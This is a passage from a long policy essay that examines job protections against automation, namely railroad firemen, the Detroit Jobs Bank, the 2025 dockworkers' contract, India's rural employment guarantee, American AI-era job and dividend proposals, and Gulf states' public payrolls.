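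The union replied with statistics linking the cuts to higher accident rates, and with medical testimony about the stress on engineers who worked without a fireman. It also blamed the cuts for a shortage of engineers, because railroads promoted firemen to engineer. The railroads disputed the link with accidents, and Emergency Board No. 177 did not find the union's evidence strong enough to justify restoring the jobs.

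The two sides settled in July 1972, 35 years after the first agreement and ten years after the presidential commission found the rule unnecessary. According to National Mediation Board (1973), the railroads agreed to keep the about 18,000 firemen still at work until they retired, resigned, died, became engineers or gave cause for dismissal. They also agreed to employ enough firemen to meet their future need for engineers, so the job survived partly as an apprenticeship.

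### What people did in the Jobs Bank

The Jobs Bank, which the United Auto Workers (UAW) and the Detroit carmakers created in their 1984 contract, paid car workers who had lost their jobs to new technology or outsourcing. As the Sun Journal explains, the companies hoped that protected workers would not fight efficiency measures. The union hoped that the expense would force the companies to find work for everybody.

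In early 2006, Ford had 1,100 workers in the Jobs Bank and General Motors (GM) had more than 5,000, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2006). Many did community service or took courses, while others watched films or did crossword puzzles. NPR's *Idled Auto Workers Tap the Jobs Bank* reported that they earned $26 an hour or more. One man who had built prototype cars for GM restored an old engine at the Oldsmobile museum in Lansing, Michigan. GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, put the cost at $400 million a year, or roughly $80,000 a person for 5,000 people.

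Some workers in the Jobs Bank told the Sun Journal that they enjoyed being paid not to work, while others found it frustrating and embarrassing. Brian Fredline, the president of a union local in Lansing, had spent time in the bank himself. He complained to Milne-Tyte (2009) that people imagined thousands of workers playing cards and checkers all day. He said his members had helped at food banks, cleaned up rivers and built several houses for the charity Habitat for Humanity.

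Fredline had an obvious interest in defending the program, and a few interviews cannot show how most participants felt. But his defense suggests a possible answer to Elster's objection that a job known to be unnecessary brings little esteem. GM did not need the workers who built houses, but the families who moved in presumably valued what they had built, while workers who watched films on full pay had no such achievement.

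The Jobs Bank closed when the companies ran out of money. In December 2008 the federal government approved about $17.4 billion in rescue loans for GM and Chrysler, on condition that they end the program. In February 2009 GM moved its remaining 1,600 participants onto unemployment benefits and a company supplement, which cut their income from nearly full wages to about 72%, according to Workforce's *UAW Agrees to Drop Jobs Bank at General Motors* (2009).

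### The dockworkers' contract of 2025

A more recent contract tries to prevent jobs from becoming unnecessary. In October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) shut down container shipping on the American East and Gulf coasts for three days. *US East and Gulf Coast Dockworkers Ratify New Six-Year Contract* (Parmar, 2025) reports that the strike ended when employers agreed to raise wages by 62% over six years, but the two sides still disagreed about automation. They resolved this dispute in January, and nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract in February 2025 (International Longshoremen's Association, 2025).

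The agreement, published by the employers' alliance USMX as its *Master Contract* (2026), runs until September 2030. It bans fully automated terminals and cargo-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Employers may introduce other technology once they and the union agree on staffing, or once an arbitrator has decided. A terminal that breaks these rules must pay $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labor.

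The hardest issue was the rail-mounted cranes that stack containers ashore. The union argued that these "semi-automated" machines already did 95% of their work without a person, according to Railway Age's *Rail-Mounted Gantry Cranes at Center of Port Labor Talks Impasse*. The employers replied in USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) that they did not want to eliminate jobs, and that ports had little room to expand and needed such cranes to handle more cargo.

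Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a New Jersey terminal where employers can assign several cranes to one worker, who lifts and places containers by video. Under the new contract, each newly installed crane must have at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. The operator may work remotely but must control the movement of the cargo. Staffing for existing cranes does not change.

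An appendix to the contract explains how people can work in stacks where containers stand only two inches apart. It recommends cameras, sensors and controls that stop the load from swinging, and claims that operators with these aids can be about as precise as automation. The employers have therefore agreed to look for technology that helps people do work a crane could do by itself. This is close to featherbedding, although the operators still move real cargo and may handle unusual situations better than the machine.

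Dockworkers also receive money for work they no longer do. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid "container royalties" on cargo that union members no longer pack or unpack by hand. The union distributes much of this money to its members on top of their wages. These payments resemble a small AI dividend, except that they go only to people who still work on the docks. Labor Notes expects the new contract to bring workers at the busiest ports tens of thousands of dollars more a year.

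### What dockworkers said they feared losing

Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, contacted dozens of union members after the strike began to find out why the dockworkers were so determined to stop automation. Seven men agreed to talk off the record. In *The real cost of job automation isn’t economic, it’s identity*, a book excerpt published in *Fortune*, Kass (2026) reports that five of them thought they could find paid work elsewhere. Four called community the most important part of the job. Five had fathers, uncles or grandfathers in the union, and five wanted a relative to join it. One said he would keep having children until he had a son who could join.

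Kass concludes that the dockworkers most feared losing the life that came with the work, including the camaraderie, mastery of a trade and a sense of legacy. These are close to the social contact and status on Jahoda's list, but her list omits family tradition. That would also be difficult to replace, because a government could put a former dockworker in a pleasant workplace but could not make it the place where his grandfather had worked.

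Interviews with seven volunteers can show that some dockworkers care about community and legacy, but not that these matter more to the union than pay. Kass writes that the union was not asking for higher wages, yet the contract that ended the dispute raises experienced workers' basic pay from $39 to $63 an hour. Dockworkers who could find other jobs might also not find ones that pay as well.

### Laws that require a human operator

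Workers can also ask legislators to protect their jobs. Some American states had "full-crew" laws that set a minimum number of people on a train, and railroads had to obey them even after the arbitrators ruled that firemen were unnecessary. In 1970 the emergency board asked the union to promise not to oppose the repeal of these laws.

Similar proposals now cover driverless vehicles. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, supported AB 33, a bill in California's 2025–26 session to ban driverless vehicles from delivering goods to homes and businesses without a human safety operator. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance that would require such an operator in every autonomous vehicle.

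Supporters argue that a person on board makes the vehicle safer. If so, the operator's job is not make-work, but the safety argument weakens as the machines improve. Even a strong union may fail to get such a law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required human operators in heavy autonomous trucks.

### Who could stop the trains

Because diesel trains could run without firemen, the firemen could not stop them without support from workers whose jobs were still necessary. In 1969 their union merged with three others to form the United Transportation Union, which had over 262,000 members, including conductors and brakemen. Only about 20,000 people still worked as firemen. In July 1970 the new union struck three large railroads, and the industry threatened to shut down all the others. President Nixon appointed Emergency Board No. 177 the same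 day. The board agreed that freight and yard diesels rarely needed firemen, but recommended that none of the firemen lose their jobs.

Car workers in the Jobs Bank likewise relied on colleagues who still made cars. In 1998, strikes at two GM plants in Flint, Michigan, halted nearly all of the company's North American production for weeks. A profitable carmaker had good reason to pay a few thousand idle workers to avoid such losses. By late 2008 GM was close to bankruptcy, and the threat of a strike was no longer much use because a strike could have destroyed the company the workers depended on.

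The ILA's president, Harold Daggett, could still promise on television in 2024 that a strike would "cripple" the economy. But according to Labor Notes, employers want automated equipment partly to reduce the effect of strikes. The limits on automation therefore protect the union's leverage as well as its members' jobs. The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (2025) reports that Daggett has also told members to stop unexplained absences, because reliability is critical to the case against automation.

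Governments can weaken such unions by restricting strikes. After the firemen's award expired in 1966, their union struck twelve railroads, but a court ended the strike within days. President Biden, by contrast, chose not to use his legal powers against the dockworkers in 2024.

Workers who are still needed may also have little reason to protect those who are not. Most locomotive engineers belonged to a different union from the firemen, and in 1964 that union won them an extra $1.50 a day for working freight and yard trains without a fireman. Two years later, its representative on a board reviewing the cuts sided with the railroads. If machines did every job better than people, there would be no needed workers left to strike on behalf of the others, whose jobs would have to depend on something else, such as a legal right.

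## A legal right to work: India's scheme and American proposals of 2026

In 2005 India's parliament passed the National Rural Employment Guarantee Act, which gave rural households a claim to work that did not depend on a strong union or a profitable employer. The act, later renamed after Mahatma Gandhi and known as MGNREGA, promised each household at least 100 days of paid work a year if its adults volunteered for unskilled manual labor. About 50 million households a year worked under the scheme in the 2010s, and about 75 million in 2020–21, during the pandemic.

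Villagers dug ponds, repaired canals and built dirt roads. The rules banned contractors and, where practicable, machines that would replace laborers. An excavator could have dug many of the ponds faster, so part of this was make-work, though the villages still got ponds. When the central government later argued against the scheme, its press office, PIB, listed the use of machines on labor-intensive projects among the abuses, along with projects that did not exist.

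### A hundred days on paper

Households got far less work than the 100 days a year the law promised. The Pioneer's *Average MGNREGS workdays fell to 43 in FY26, lowest in decade* (2026) gives official averages of 43 days per household in the year to March 2026, and between 38 and 52 days in every year since 2008–09. Some households wanted fewer than 100 days, but the economist Sukhtankar, in a review of research on the scheme, calls "guarantee" a misnomer because officials ration access. In Assam, a state of more than 30 million people, only 7,228 households worked the full 100 days last year, according to The Sentinel's *Only 7,228 Households Got 100 Days’ Work Last Year*.

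A villager cannot start digging a public pond until local officials open a site. If they don't, the state government owes the villager an unemployment allowance after 15 days. The central government paid all the wages and the states paid the allowance, as Rout (2025) explains in *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*. States therefore had a financial reason to provide work. But an official could avoid both providing work and triggering the allowance by never recording the application.

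### An experiment on 157 subdistricts

Even a badly run job guarantee can change what other employers pay. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) measured this effect in *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs*, using a reform in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. The state was introducing cards that identified workers by their fingerprints when they collected their wages. The researchers randomized the order in which 157 subdistricts of about 60,000 people each received the cards, with 112 getting them early and 45 later. The cards did not raise the official wage, but workers were paid faster and officials stole less of the money.

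About two years later, households that used the scheme earned 14% more in the early subdistricts than in the late ones, and poverty was 26% lower. About a seventh of the extra income came from the scheme's public work. The rest came from elsewhere, mostly because private employers paid higher wages and hired more.

Private jobs grew even though economists often expect employers to hire fewer people when wages rise. Muralidharan and colleagues think landowners had been able to hold wages down because villagers had few other places to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each laborer adds 300 rupees a day to a landowner's harvest and ten laborers work for 200 each. An eleventh would come only for 220, and the other ten would then want 220 too. Hiring him would cost the landowner 420 rupees a day, so the landowner does not hire him. Now suppose everyone can get reliable public work at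 250 rupees. The landowner has to pay all ten laborers 250 to keep them, but an eleventh now costs only another 250. That is less than the 300 he adds to the harvest, so the landowner hires him.

Several other findings fit this account. The lowest wage people said they would accept rose, income from owning land fell, and private employment grew most in villages where a few families owned much of the land. Ideas for India's *How reforming India's workfare programme raised private sector earnings* adds that landholders had vehemently opposed the scheme's introduction. Workers with more money to spend may also have helped local businesses, which hired more people despite the higher wages. The experiment compared a well-run guarantee with a badly run one, so it cannot show what would have happened without any guarantee.

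The laborer gains because the landowner still wants to hire him. If a machine could do his day's work for 40 rupees, the landowner would not pay him more than that, even if he threatened to leave for a better-paid public job. The public job would still pay him 250 rupees, but the extra 1,200 rupees from private employers would disappear. The guarantee had freed him from dependence on the landowner, but with no other possible employer, he would depend on the officials who open the work sites.

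### The law of December 2025

On December 16, 2025, the government introduced a bill to replace MGNREGA, and it became law within a week. The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act, or VB-G RAM G, took effect on July 1, 2026. On paper the new right is more generous, since it promises 125 days of work instead of 100, and it keeps the unemployment allowance.

Funding for the guarantee is less secure. According to Rout, most states now pay 40% of the cost, including wages. The central government also sets its contribution to each state in advance, and a state that spends more has to cover the whole excess. The average wage is 283 rupees (about $3) a day, according to Prokerala's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026), so a state pays 113 rupees in wages for a day of work within its allocation and the full 283 beyond it. Under the old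 law, it paid none of these wages. A state that refuses someone work owes them about 71 rupees a day at first, if the allowance stays at the old minimum of a quarter of the wage. Most states can therefore now save money by refusing people work, even if they pay every allowance they owe.

Sangeetha G (2026), in *States' Fiscal Burden Set to Rise 4-Fold To 35,300 Crore*, put the states' new bill at 353 billion rupees and reported that a few states would spend 5 to 24 times as much as before. The official budget implies that the states will pay more than 550 billion, since the central government provides 957 billion for the first nine months, out of a total of more than 1.51 trillion.

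The act also requires states to suspend the work for up to 60 days a year around sowing and harvest, when farmers need laborers most. The pause makes it easier for farmers to find workers, but it also takes away the laborers' alternative to farm work when that alternative would do most to raise private wages.

In July 2026, its first month, the new scheme provided 76.7 million days of work, half the 153.3 million of a year earlier, the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam reported in August. Central government sources blamed the sowing pause, delays in the changeover and lower migration of laborers from states such as Bihar and West Bengal, according to the business news site Moneycontrol Hindi. The pace then recovered somewhat, and by September 24 the scheme had provided a total of 317 million days, still less than three for each of the 109 million workers on its books.

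Opposition parties and civil society groups say the new law weakens the right to work. The government replies that the old scheme was losing money to corruption and had reached its limits. Both may be correct. The right has survived in name for two decades, probably because so many voters use it that no government has dared to abolish it. But parliament took only days to change who pays for it, and a household's 125 days of work now depend on its state's finances.

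### Two questions from Leontief

The American debate of 2026 is about people who have not yet lost their jobs. The journalist Robert Kuttner's *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?* (2026) revives a parable from the economist Wassily Leontief, who more than 70 years ago imagined an economy so automated that only one worker remained, to flip the switch. Leontief asked who would get the wealth and what everyone else would do for a living. Some American proposals mainly try to share the wealth, while others try to find people something to do.

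On September 17, Ayanna Pressley, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, reintroduced a 2021 resolution that calls for an enforceable legal right to a good job for every adult who wants one. *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (Office of Ayanna Pressley, 2026) describes public jobs in child care, elder care, transit and environmental protection, with health insurance and union rights. The federal government would pay for the program, and local governments would run it with community groups. The resolution would not create any jobs by itself, since Congress would still have to pass a law and fund the program.

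The jobs would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). A full-time worker at that rate earns $52,000 a year, so hiring the roughly seven million Americans now unemployed would cost about $360 billion a year in wages, before benefits, materials and supervision. More people than that would probably apply, because many people with jobs earn less than $25 an hour. Pressley's office sees this as an advantage because low-wage employers would have to raise pay to keep their staff. Employers did so in Andhra Pradesh, but as there, the pressure to raise pay would last only while they needed workers.

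The case for a job guarantee usually starts from the idea that there will always be unmet needs, as The Mint Magazine's *Making a job guarantee work* puts it. That is probably true even in a very rich society. But if machines did every job better, an unmet need alone would be a reason to buy another machine rather than hire a person.

### Sperling's case for full employment

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, wants AI policy to aim for full employment. In *On AI* (Sperling, 2026), published on November 20, he criticizes plans to pay everyone an equal share of AI's gains. He argues that these plans undervalue the purpose and companionship people get from work and overlook how full employment raises wages and gives workers bargaining power. He also argues that they miss the chance to pay people for work the country needs, particularly care, and would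 probably use up money that could create jobs.

Sperling's main precedent is the New Deal, the recovery program that Franklin Roosevelt began in 1933, when a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Roosevelt's aides told him that sending checks would be much cheaper than housing, feeding and supervising people in public jobs, but he chose the jobs to preserve people's "self-respect, their self-reliance and courage and determination". He also believed that taxpayers would support the unemployed more willingly if they saw them contributing. Roosevelt knowingly relied on an assumption that Elster disputed, that a job can give people self-respect even if it costs more than it produces.

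As evidence for that bet, Sperling cites a finding that men who took part in the Civilian Conservation Corps, which sent young men to plant trees and build parks, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. But most of these men went on to work in an economy that badly needed labor, first for the war and then for the postwar boom. Their higher earnings show that the program prepared them for other jobs, and are weak evidence of what a program that people would never leave would do for them.

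Sperling's argument about bargaining power has the same limit as Pressley's. Full employment makes workers powerful because employers have trouble replacing them. In an automated economy, enough government jobs could keep unemployment low, but a private employer could still replace any worker with a machine. In his January essay, *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling distinguishes between AI disrupting millions of jobs and AI pushing people out of the workforce for good. His program suits the first case much better.

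Supporters of a bill from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, quoted in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026), say it would tax big technology companies to pay for training, paid work that carries a credential, and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs. A credential is valuable if an employer wants the skill, so this part of the plan also requires jobs for people to return to.

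### Dividends and ordinary welfare

AI dividends could be paid even if no one needed human labor. In some of the plans Sperling describes, a public fund would own shares in AI companies and pay every American the same amount each year, as Alaska pays its residents from the income of a fund built on oil money. In others, known as universal basic capital, the government would give people the shares themselves. Supporters hope that people who owned shares would feel they had a stake in the technology and would gain more if it did well.

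The $360 billion that could pay seven million people $52,000 each would give every American a little over $1,000 a year if it were paid out as an equal dividend. That is too little to replace a salary, which is partly why Sperling wants to spend the money on jobs. The comparison would change if machines did nearly all the work, because there would be far more income to share and almost everyone would need it.

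Matt Bruenig, founder of the People's Policy Project, the think tank that objected to job guarantees in 2018, thinks governments need no new kind of policy to deal with AI's effects on income and wealth. *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (Bruenig, 2026) points out that Americans already move from a job to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Bruenig would give people without jobs generous unemployment benefits, and give everybody, employed or not, child allowances, child care, education and health care. Taxes would pay for this, and the public could own more of the country's capital if wealth became too concentrated.

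Bruenig also doubts that a few AI companies will capture most of the national income, because customers can easily switch between hundreds of models, many of which they can run for free on their own computers. The best open models still trail the leading ones by some months. But if he is right, competition would pass most of the gains on to the businesses and consumers who use AI. A dividend fund that owned only AI companies could then pay out very little even if AI transformed the economy. A fund that owned a share of every company, or a broad tax on profits, would be safer.

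Most of Bruenig's programs would work without demand for human labor. Unemployment benefits are the exception, since governments usually limit how long people can draw them and require recipients to look for a job. If there were no jobs, a government would have to drop both conditions, and the benefit would become a dividend for people without work. The government would also have to replace the taxes it now collects on wages.

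### Meaning, useless tasks and who decides

Sperling's claim that cash does not replace everything a job provides is better supported than his opponents' view. Paid work helped refugees in Bangladesh more than cash did, and long-term unemployed Austrians benefited from guaranteed jobs. American voters seem to agree with him. In a Blue Rose Research poll cited by Bruenig, 54% said the government should respond to AI unemployment by creating good-paying jobs, and only 17% preferred direct income support. But few people would call digging a pond by hand a "good-paying job" when an excavator is available. And in the survey that offered workers a guaranteed income, most said they would leave their job for an income equal to their full salary or less.

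Pressley's plan carries the greatest risk of useless tasks, because it would have to provide a job for every applicant even if there weren't enough useful work. A town with 500 applicants and useful work for 300 would have to invent tasks for the rest or turn them away, and India has mostly turned people away. The work India did provide may have been useful, but Sukhtankar concludes that its overall effect on rural productivity is still unknown. Sperling avoids part of this problem by not promising every applicant a job and by concentrating on care, which people may want from a human even if a machine could do it. Dividends and welfare programs create no useless tasks, but they leave people to find their own purpose.

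A job guarantee also requires someone to decide what counts as work. Indian village councils choose projects, but only from a list that the central government sets. In October 2026 the rural development ministry expanded the list from 266 kinds of work to 375, including artificial glaciers, according to Prokerala's *Centre expands rural job scheme* (2026). Pressley would leave more of the choice to local communities, but the federal government would control the money, as India's central government increasingly does.

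Sperling wants governments to recognize much more unpaid care and public service as work, and to support it with tax relief or pay. This could bring respect and income to people who already do something useful, but officials would have to decide what counts. They might pay a woman who looks after her father at home and refuse the neighbor who sits with him every afternoon. A dividend would go to both without an application, but also to relatives who provide no care.

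## Gulf states: government jobs as a share of the oil money

The six oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf have had enough money to put most of their working citizens on the state payroll. These jobs are one of the main ways their rulers share the oil income, along with cheap energy and free schools and hospitals. In *The case for an Arabian Universal Basic Income*, Hertog (2020) estimated that about two thirds of employed citizens had a public job.

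Foreigners do most of the other work. Migration Information Source counts 30 million of them, more than half of all residents, and their share ranges from 40% in Oman to 88% in Qatar. Hertog (2014) explains that private employers prefer migrants because they are cheap and easy to control, while citizens prefer state jobs because they expect the pay and conditions of a government office. Migrants give Gulf employers what machines would give them in an automated economy, a way to get the same work done for less.

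### Kuwait's payroll

At the end of June 2026, 397,165 Kuwaitis worked in the public sector, or 80.1% of the citizen workforce, according to GPA's *Public-private employment divide persists* (2026). Foreigners made up 96.4% of the private workforce, and all 883,308 domestic workers were foreign. In 2018, 335,000 Kuwaitis held public jobs and only 64,000 held private ones, according to Hertog's *Reforming the Gulf rentier state*. The state has added roughly 60,000 citizens to its payroll in eight years, despite a long-standing policy of moving them into private firms.

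Kuwait's finance ministry reported spending 19.2 billion dinars on salaries and subsidies in the year to March 2026. Subsidies accounted for 4.2 billion, leaving about 15 billion dinars ($48 billion) for salaries, nearly two thirds of all government spending. Oil brought in 13.6 billion, which was not enough to cover salaries. It was an unusually bad year, with oil revenue down 30% from about 19 billion the year before.

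The current year may be worse. World Bank's *Kuwait* (April 2026) reports that the war in the region had halted all of the country's oil exports. In September, Kuwait's Emir let the government draw on the country's long-term savings, the Future Generations Fund, within strict limits (MEED's *Kuwait ends ban on borrowing from wealth fund* (2026)). IMF's *Kuwait* (2026) recommends controlling the wage bill and narrowing the gap between public and private pay.

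Nobody has published a reliable count of how many of these employees the state could do without. Basic Income Today's *New policy paper in Kuwait proposes that a high universal basic income* reports investment consultant Al-Salim's view that constitutional guarantees of government jobs have bloated the public sector. Absence is common enough that in 2024 the civil service began requiring employees to scan in a third time, in the middle of the working day, to show they were still at work.

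In September 2026 Kuwait's education ministry moved to dismiss 7,019 surplus teachers to save 42 million dinars, according to Arab Times' *7,019 Teachers Face Termination as Kuwait Moves to Cut KD 42 Million* (2026). If that is the saving for a full year, it is about 500 dinars a month per teacher. Arab Times' *Kuwait private-sector salaries for Kuwaiti citizens jump 29.1%* (2026) reports that Kuwaitis in private firms earn 1,433 dinars a month, so most of these teachers were probably foreigners.

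Kuwait's government hires many citizens mainly to give them an income, often for jobs a foreigner would do for less. Those jobs are make-work even when the work is useful, and plenty of state employees do useful work such as teaching and firefighting.

### How citizens regard these jobs

There is little evidence on whether government jobs give people self-respect. Citizens want them, and many would rather stay unemployed than take a private job. But government jobs also pay more, have shorter hours and are more secure, so this preference is weak evidence that people find the work meaningful. Hertog put the pay gap between the sectors at about $1,400 a month for Kuwaitis in 2020.

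Erik Gandini's documentary *After Work* (2023) includes Kuwaiti state employees who describe having nothing to do all day, though they may not be typical, since filmmakers look for striking cases. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) reports how Qataris chose between competing subsidies and kinds of state spending. Their choices show which benefits they most want to keep, but can't show how it feels to hold an unneeded job.

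Ennis, who studies young Omanis in the labor market, finds that many do not feel they belong in much of the private sector in their own country. Elster expected people to look down on jobs that the state creates, but government jobs are the norm for Gulf citizens, who may have to explain taking a private one. This fits the idea that an unneeded job harms people's self-respect less when most of their neighbors have one too. Testing that idea would require giving something like the Marienthal questionnaire to Kuwaitis in both busy and idle government posts.

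### Young people without a post

The poorer monarchies can no longer hire everyone. Gulf House puts the share of working citizens in government jobs at 83.6% in Kuwait, 43.6% in Oman and 33.3% in Saudi Arabia. Governments rarely dismiss citizens, so when money runs short they stop hiring, which hurts young people looking for work. Hertog found a similar divide across the Arab world in an article for the Economic Research Forum (2023). Public employees almost never leave their jobs, and their benefits use up money that could have supported people outside the public sector.

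Hertog (2025), in *When rentier patronage breaks down*, argues that young citizens shut out of government jobs form a new social class. They have to compete with low-cost migrants for private jobs, on much worse terms than their parents had in government. Hertog thinks this division helps explain political unrest in the region since the late 2000s. It has also unexpectedly led labor organizations that represent these citizens to begin showing solidarity with migrant workers. They have a practical reason to do so, since employers would find it harder to use migrants as cheap replacements if migrants had better pay and more rights.

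Hertog had earlier proposed sharing the money as cash instead. Kuwait would cut its energy subsidies and use the savings to pay every citizen a monthly grant. Adults without state jobs would get $700, children $230, and state employees about $200, enough to cover their higher energy bills. A couple with three children and no government job would receive $2,090 a month. The state would also stop hiring and let its workforce shrink. A 10% cut in the payroll could raise the grants to adults by another $650 a month.

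People would keep the grant if they took a job, so the grant and a modest private wage together could make an acceptable income. They would also have more reason to learn skills that private employers want, though like the training in Senator Kelly's bill, this helps only while employers need people. Hertog calculated that Kuwaiti households in all the main income groups would gain, and poorer ones would gain most. Kuwait has adopted neither this plan nor Al-Salim's far more generous one, which would give every adult about $50,000 a year with no duties attached.

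### Oil and democracy

A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource and taxes its people little. In the theory that Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani set out in 1987, a government that depends on taxes needs people to earn money and hand over part of it, and taxpayers can ask for a say in government in return. Oil income lets a government do without their money and spend some of its own on discouraging opposition. Kuwait has no personal income tax, so its public employees receive money from the state without supplying much of its revenue.

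Oil exporters are on average less democratic than other countries, as Michael Ross showed in 2001, but oil may not be the reason. Many of them had autocratic rulers before they drilled for oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries over long periods, and did not find that they became less democratic as their resource income grew. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on whether the income goes to the rulers.

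Countries that were already democratic when they found oil seem to escape the damage. The Intelligence Curse, an essay that extends the argument from oil to AI, cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that started out relatively democratic did not. Norway, the best-known example, had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption and an active press, when it found oil in the 1960s. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden doubts that countries with very different politics could easily copy Norway.

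Norway has stayed democratic while its government has had a great deal of oil money, but it is weaker evidence than it looks for a future without human labor. Oil supplies only about 30% of state revenue, so the government still depends on workers' taxes.

### Why Oman built schools and Equatorial Guinea did not

Some oil-rich autocrats spend heavily on their people, while others spend almost nothing. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor when their long-serving rulers took power in the 1970s, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and the president's small circle kept the oil money.

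Eibl and Hertog assume that a ruler with oil gains little from educating people whose taxes he doesn't need, and may fear what they will do with an education. He provides schools and clinics when an organized movement with mass support threatens to take over the central government, because these services may win back its supporters. A ruler with oil can pay for both welfare and soldiers, while a poor ruler facing the same threat often has to choose. Welfare won't win over separatists, because they want their own country.

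Oman went through each of these steps. Sultan Said bin Taimur refused to spend the new oil money, and his 1968 budget gave 75% to defense and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." A rebellion had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and by 1968 its leaders were Marxists who wanted to liberate the whole country. When a second group attacked in the north in 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support.

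Qaboos more than doubled government spending by 1971. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Qaboos also relied on force. Defense and security still took 45% of a much larger budget in 1975, and by 1976 his forces had defeated the rebels.

Eibl and Hertog tested whether this held elsewhere by comparing countries that faced such movements with a weighted mix of countries that did not. In oil-rich countries that faced them, the share of young people in secondary school averaged 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in the weighted mix. Access to health care also became more equal. Eibl and Hertog found no consistent improvement in countries without much oil or where the rebels were separatists.

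The school result rests on only nine threatened oil states, and because revolts don't happen at random, those states may have differed from the rest in other ways. The pattern held for left-wing movements but not clearly for religious or fascist ones, perhaps because only the left demanded a share of the wealth. Eibl and Hertog measured health and education because records of public employment are poor, so their statistics don't directly cover government jobs.

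The response to the Arab protests of 2011 suggests that jobs follow the same logic. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Sultan Qaboos answered demonstrations in Oman by announcing 50,000 new government jobs, a benefit of $390 a month for the unemployed and higher pay for state employees. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) concludes that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but a small share can trigger it.

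If Eibl and Hertog are right, the Omanis who gained schools and clinics got them because of a rebellion that the government crushed. A ruler who no longer feared a revolt would have less reason to be generous, although cutting existing benefits could itself start one.

### Kuwait without a parliament

Kuwait's National Assembly was the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf, and its members often blocked economic reforms that threatened voters' benefits. Four fifths of working Kuwaitis were state employees, so most working voters could influence their own jobs and pay through the assembly. In May 2024 the Emir, Sheikh Mishal, dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, and the state employees did not stop him.

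The government has since restricted political rights further. In August 2026 a decree took the right to vote or stand for parliament from naturalized citizens (Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026)). The same changes widened the grounds for revoking citizenship, after a campaign that had already taken it from thousands of people (The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026)). Guaranteed jobs are for nationals, so someone who loses citizenship can lose a salary as well as a vote. In September the country's highest appeal court sentenced many former members of parliament to prison (Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026)).

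State employees have also lost a way to defend their pay. In June 2026 a panel of the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to a civil service pay decision (Arab Times' *Court axes pay appeal* (2026)). Al-Jarida reported that, in the same ruling, the panel upheld the law suspending the assembly's internal rules.

Yet the share of Kuwaitis in public employment has barely changed since late 2025, and in September 2026 the government improved teachers' pay by decree (Arab Times' *Kuwait enhances teachers' salaries and incentives* (2026)). A drive to shrink the state has saved little. Al-Jarida's *17 جهة حكومية خفضت مصروفاتها في 2026/2025.. والحصيلة 133 مليون دينار فقط* (2026) added up the accounts of 25 public bodies and found that their spending had fallen by about 3%. One of them, the National Assembly, never met that year but spent 12.4 million dinars (about $40 million).

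Kuwaitis have so far kept their share of the oil money but lost the vote. The ruler may still fear how they would react to a pay cut, but that fear did not protect their parliament. It is hard to say how much their dependence on the state contributed to this loss, because some Kuwaitis had tired of years of deadlock between the assembly and the cabinet, and the prison sentences and loss of citizenship would discourage protest anywhere.

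The suspension may also be temporary. Earlier emirs closed the assembly in 1976 and 1986, and elections resumed both times. The second closure ended after Iraq invaded in 1990 and the exiled ruling family, needing its citizens' support, promised to restore the constitution.

### An economy that still needs workers and soldiers

The Gulf economies still depend on human labor, which foreigners supply. If Kuwait's 2.8 million foreign workers stopped work, shops and building sites would close within days. But being needed gives people leverage only if they have some freedom to withhold their work. These workers cannot vote, and under the sponsorship system known as *kafala* their right to stay is tied to an employer, so a worker who organizes a strike risks deportation. *Expatriates and the Gulf Monarchies* argues that the presence of foreign workers has been a political advantage for the rulers.

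Some citizens still do work that the state cannot easily replace. In April 2016, Kuwaiti oil workers struck against planned cuts to their pay and benefits, and production at first fell by more than half. They called off the strike after three days. A strike by clerks in an overstaffed ministry would hardly have affected the country's income.

Gulf rulers also need soldiers and police who will obey them. They can recruit some abroad, as Bahrain does, but foreign recruits can also refuse orders or change sides. Japan's government could safely end the samurai's stipends only once it had conscripts to replace them. No Gulf ruler can yet do without human soldiers, so even citizens with nothing to do in their government jobs may have relatives in uniform whose loyalty the ruler has to keep.

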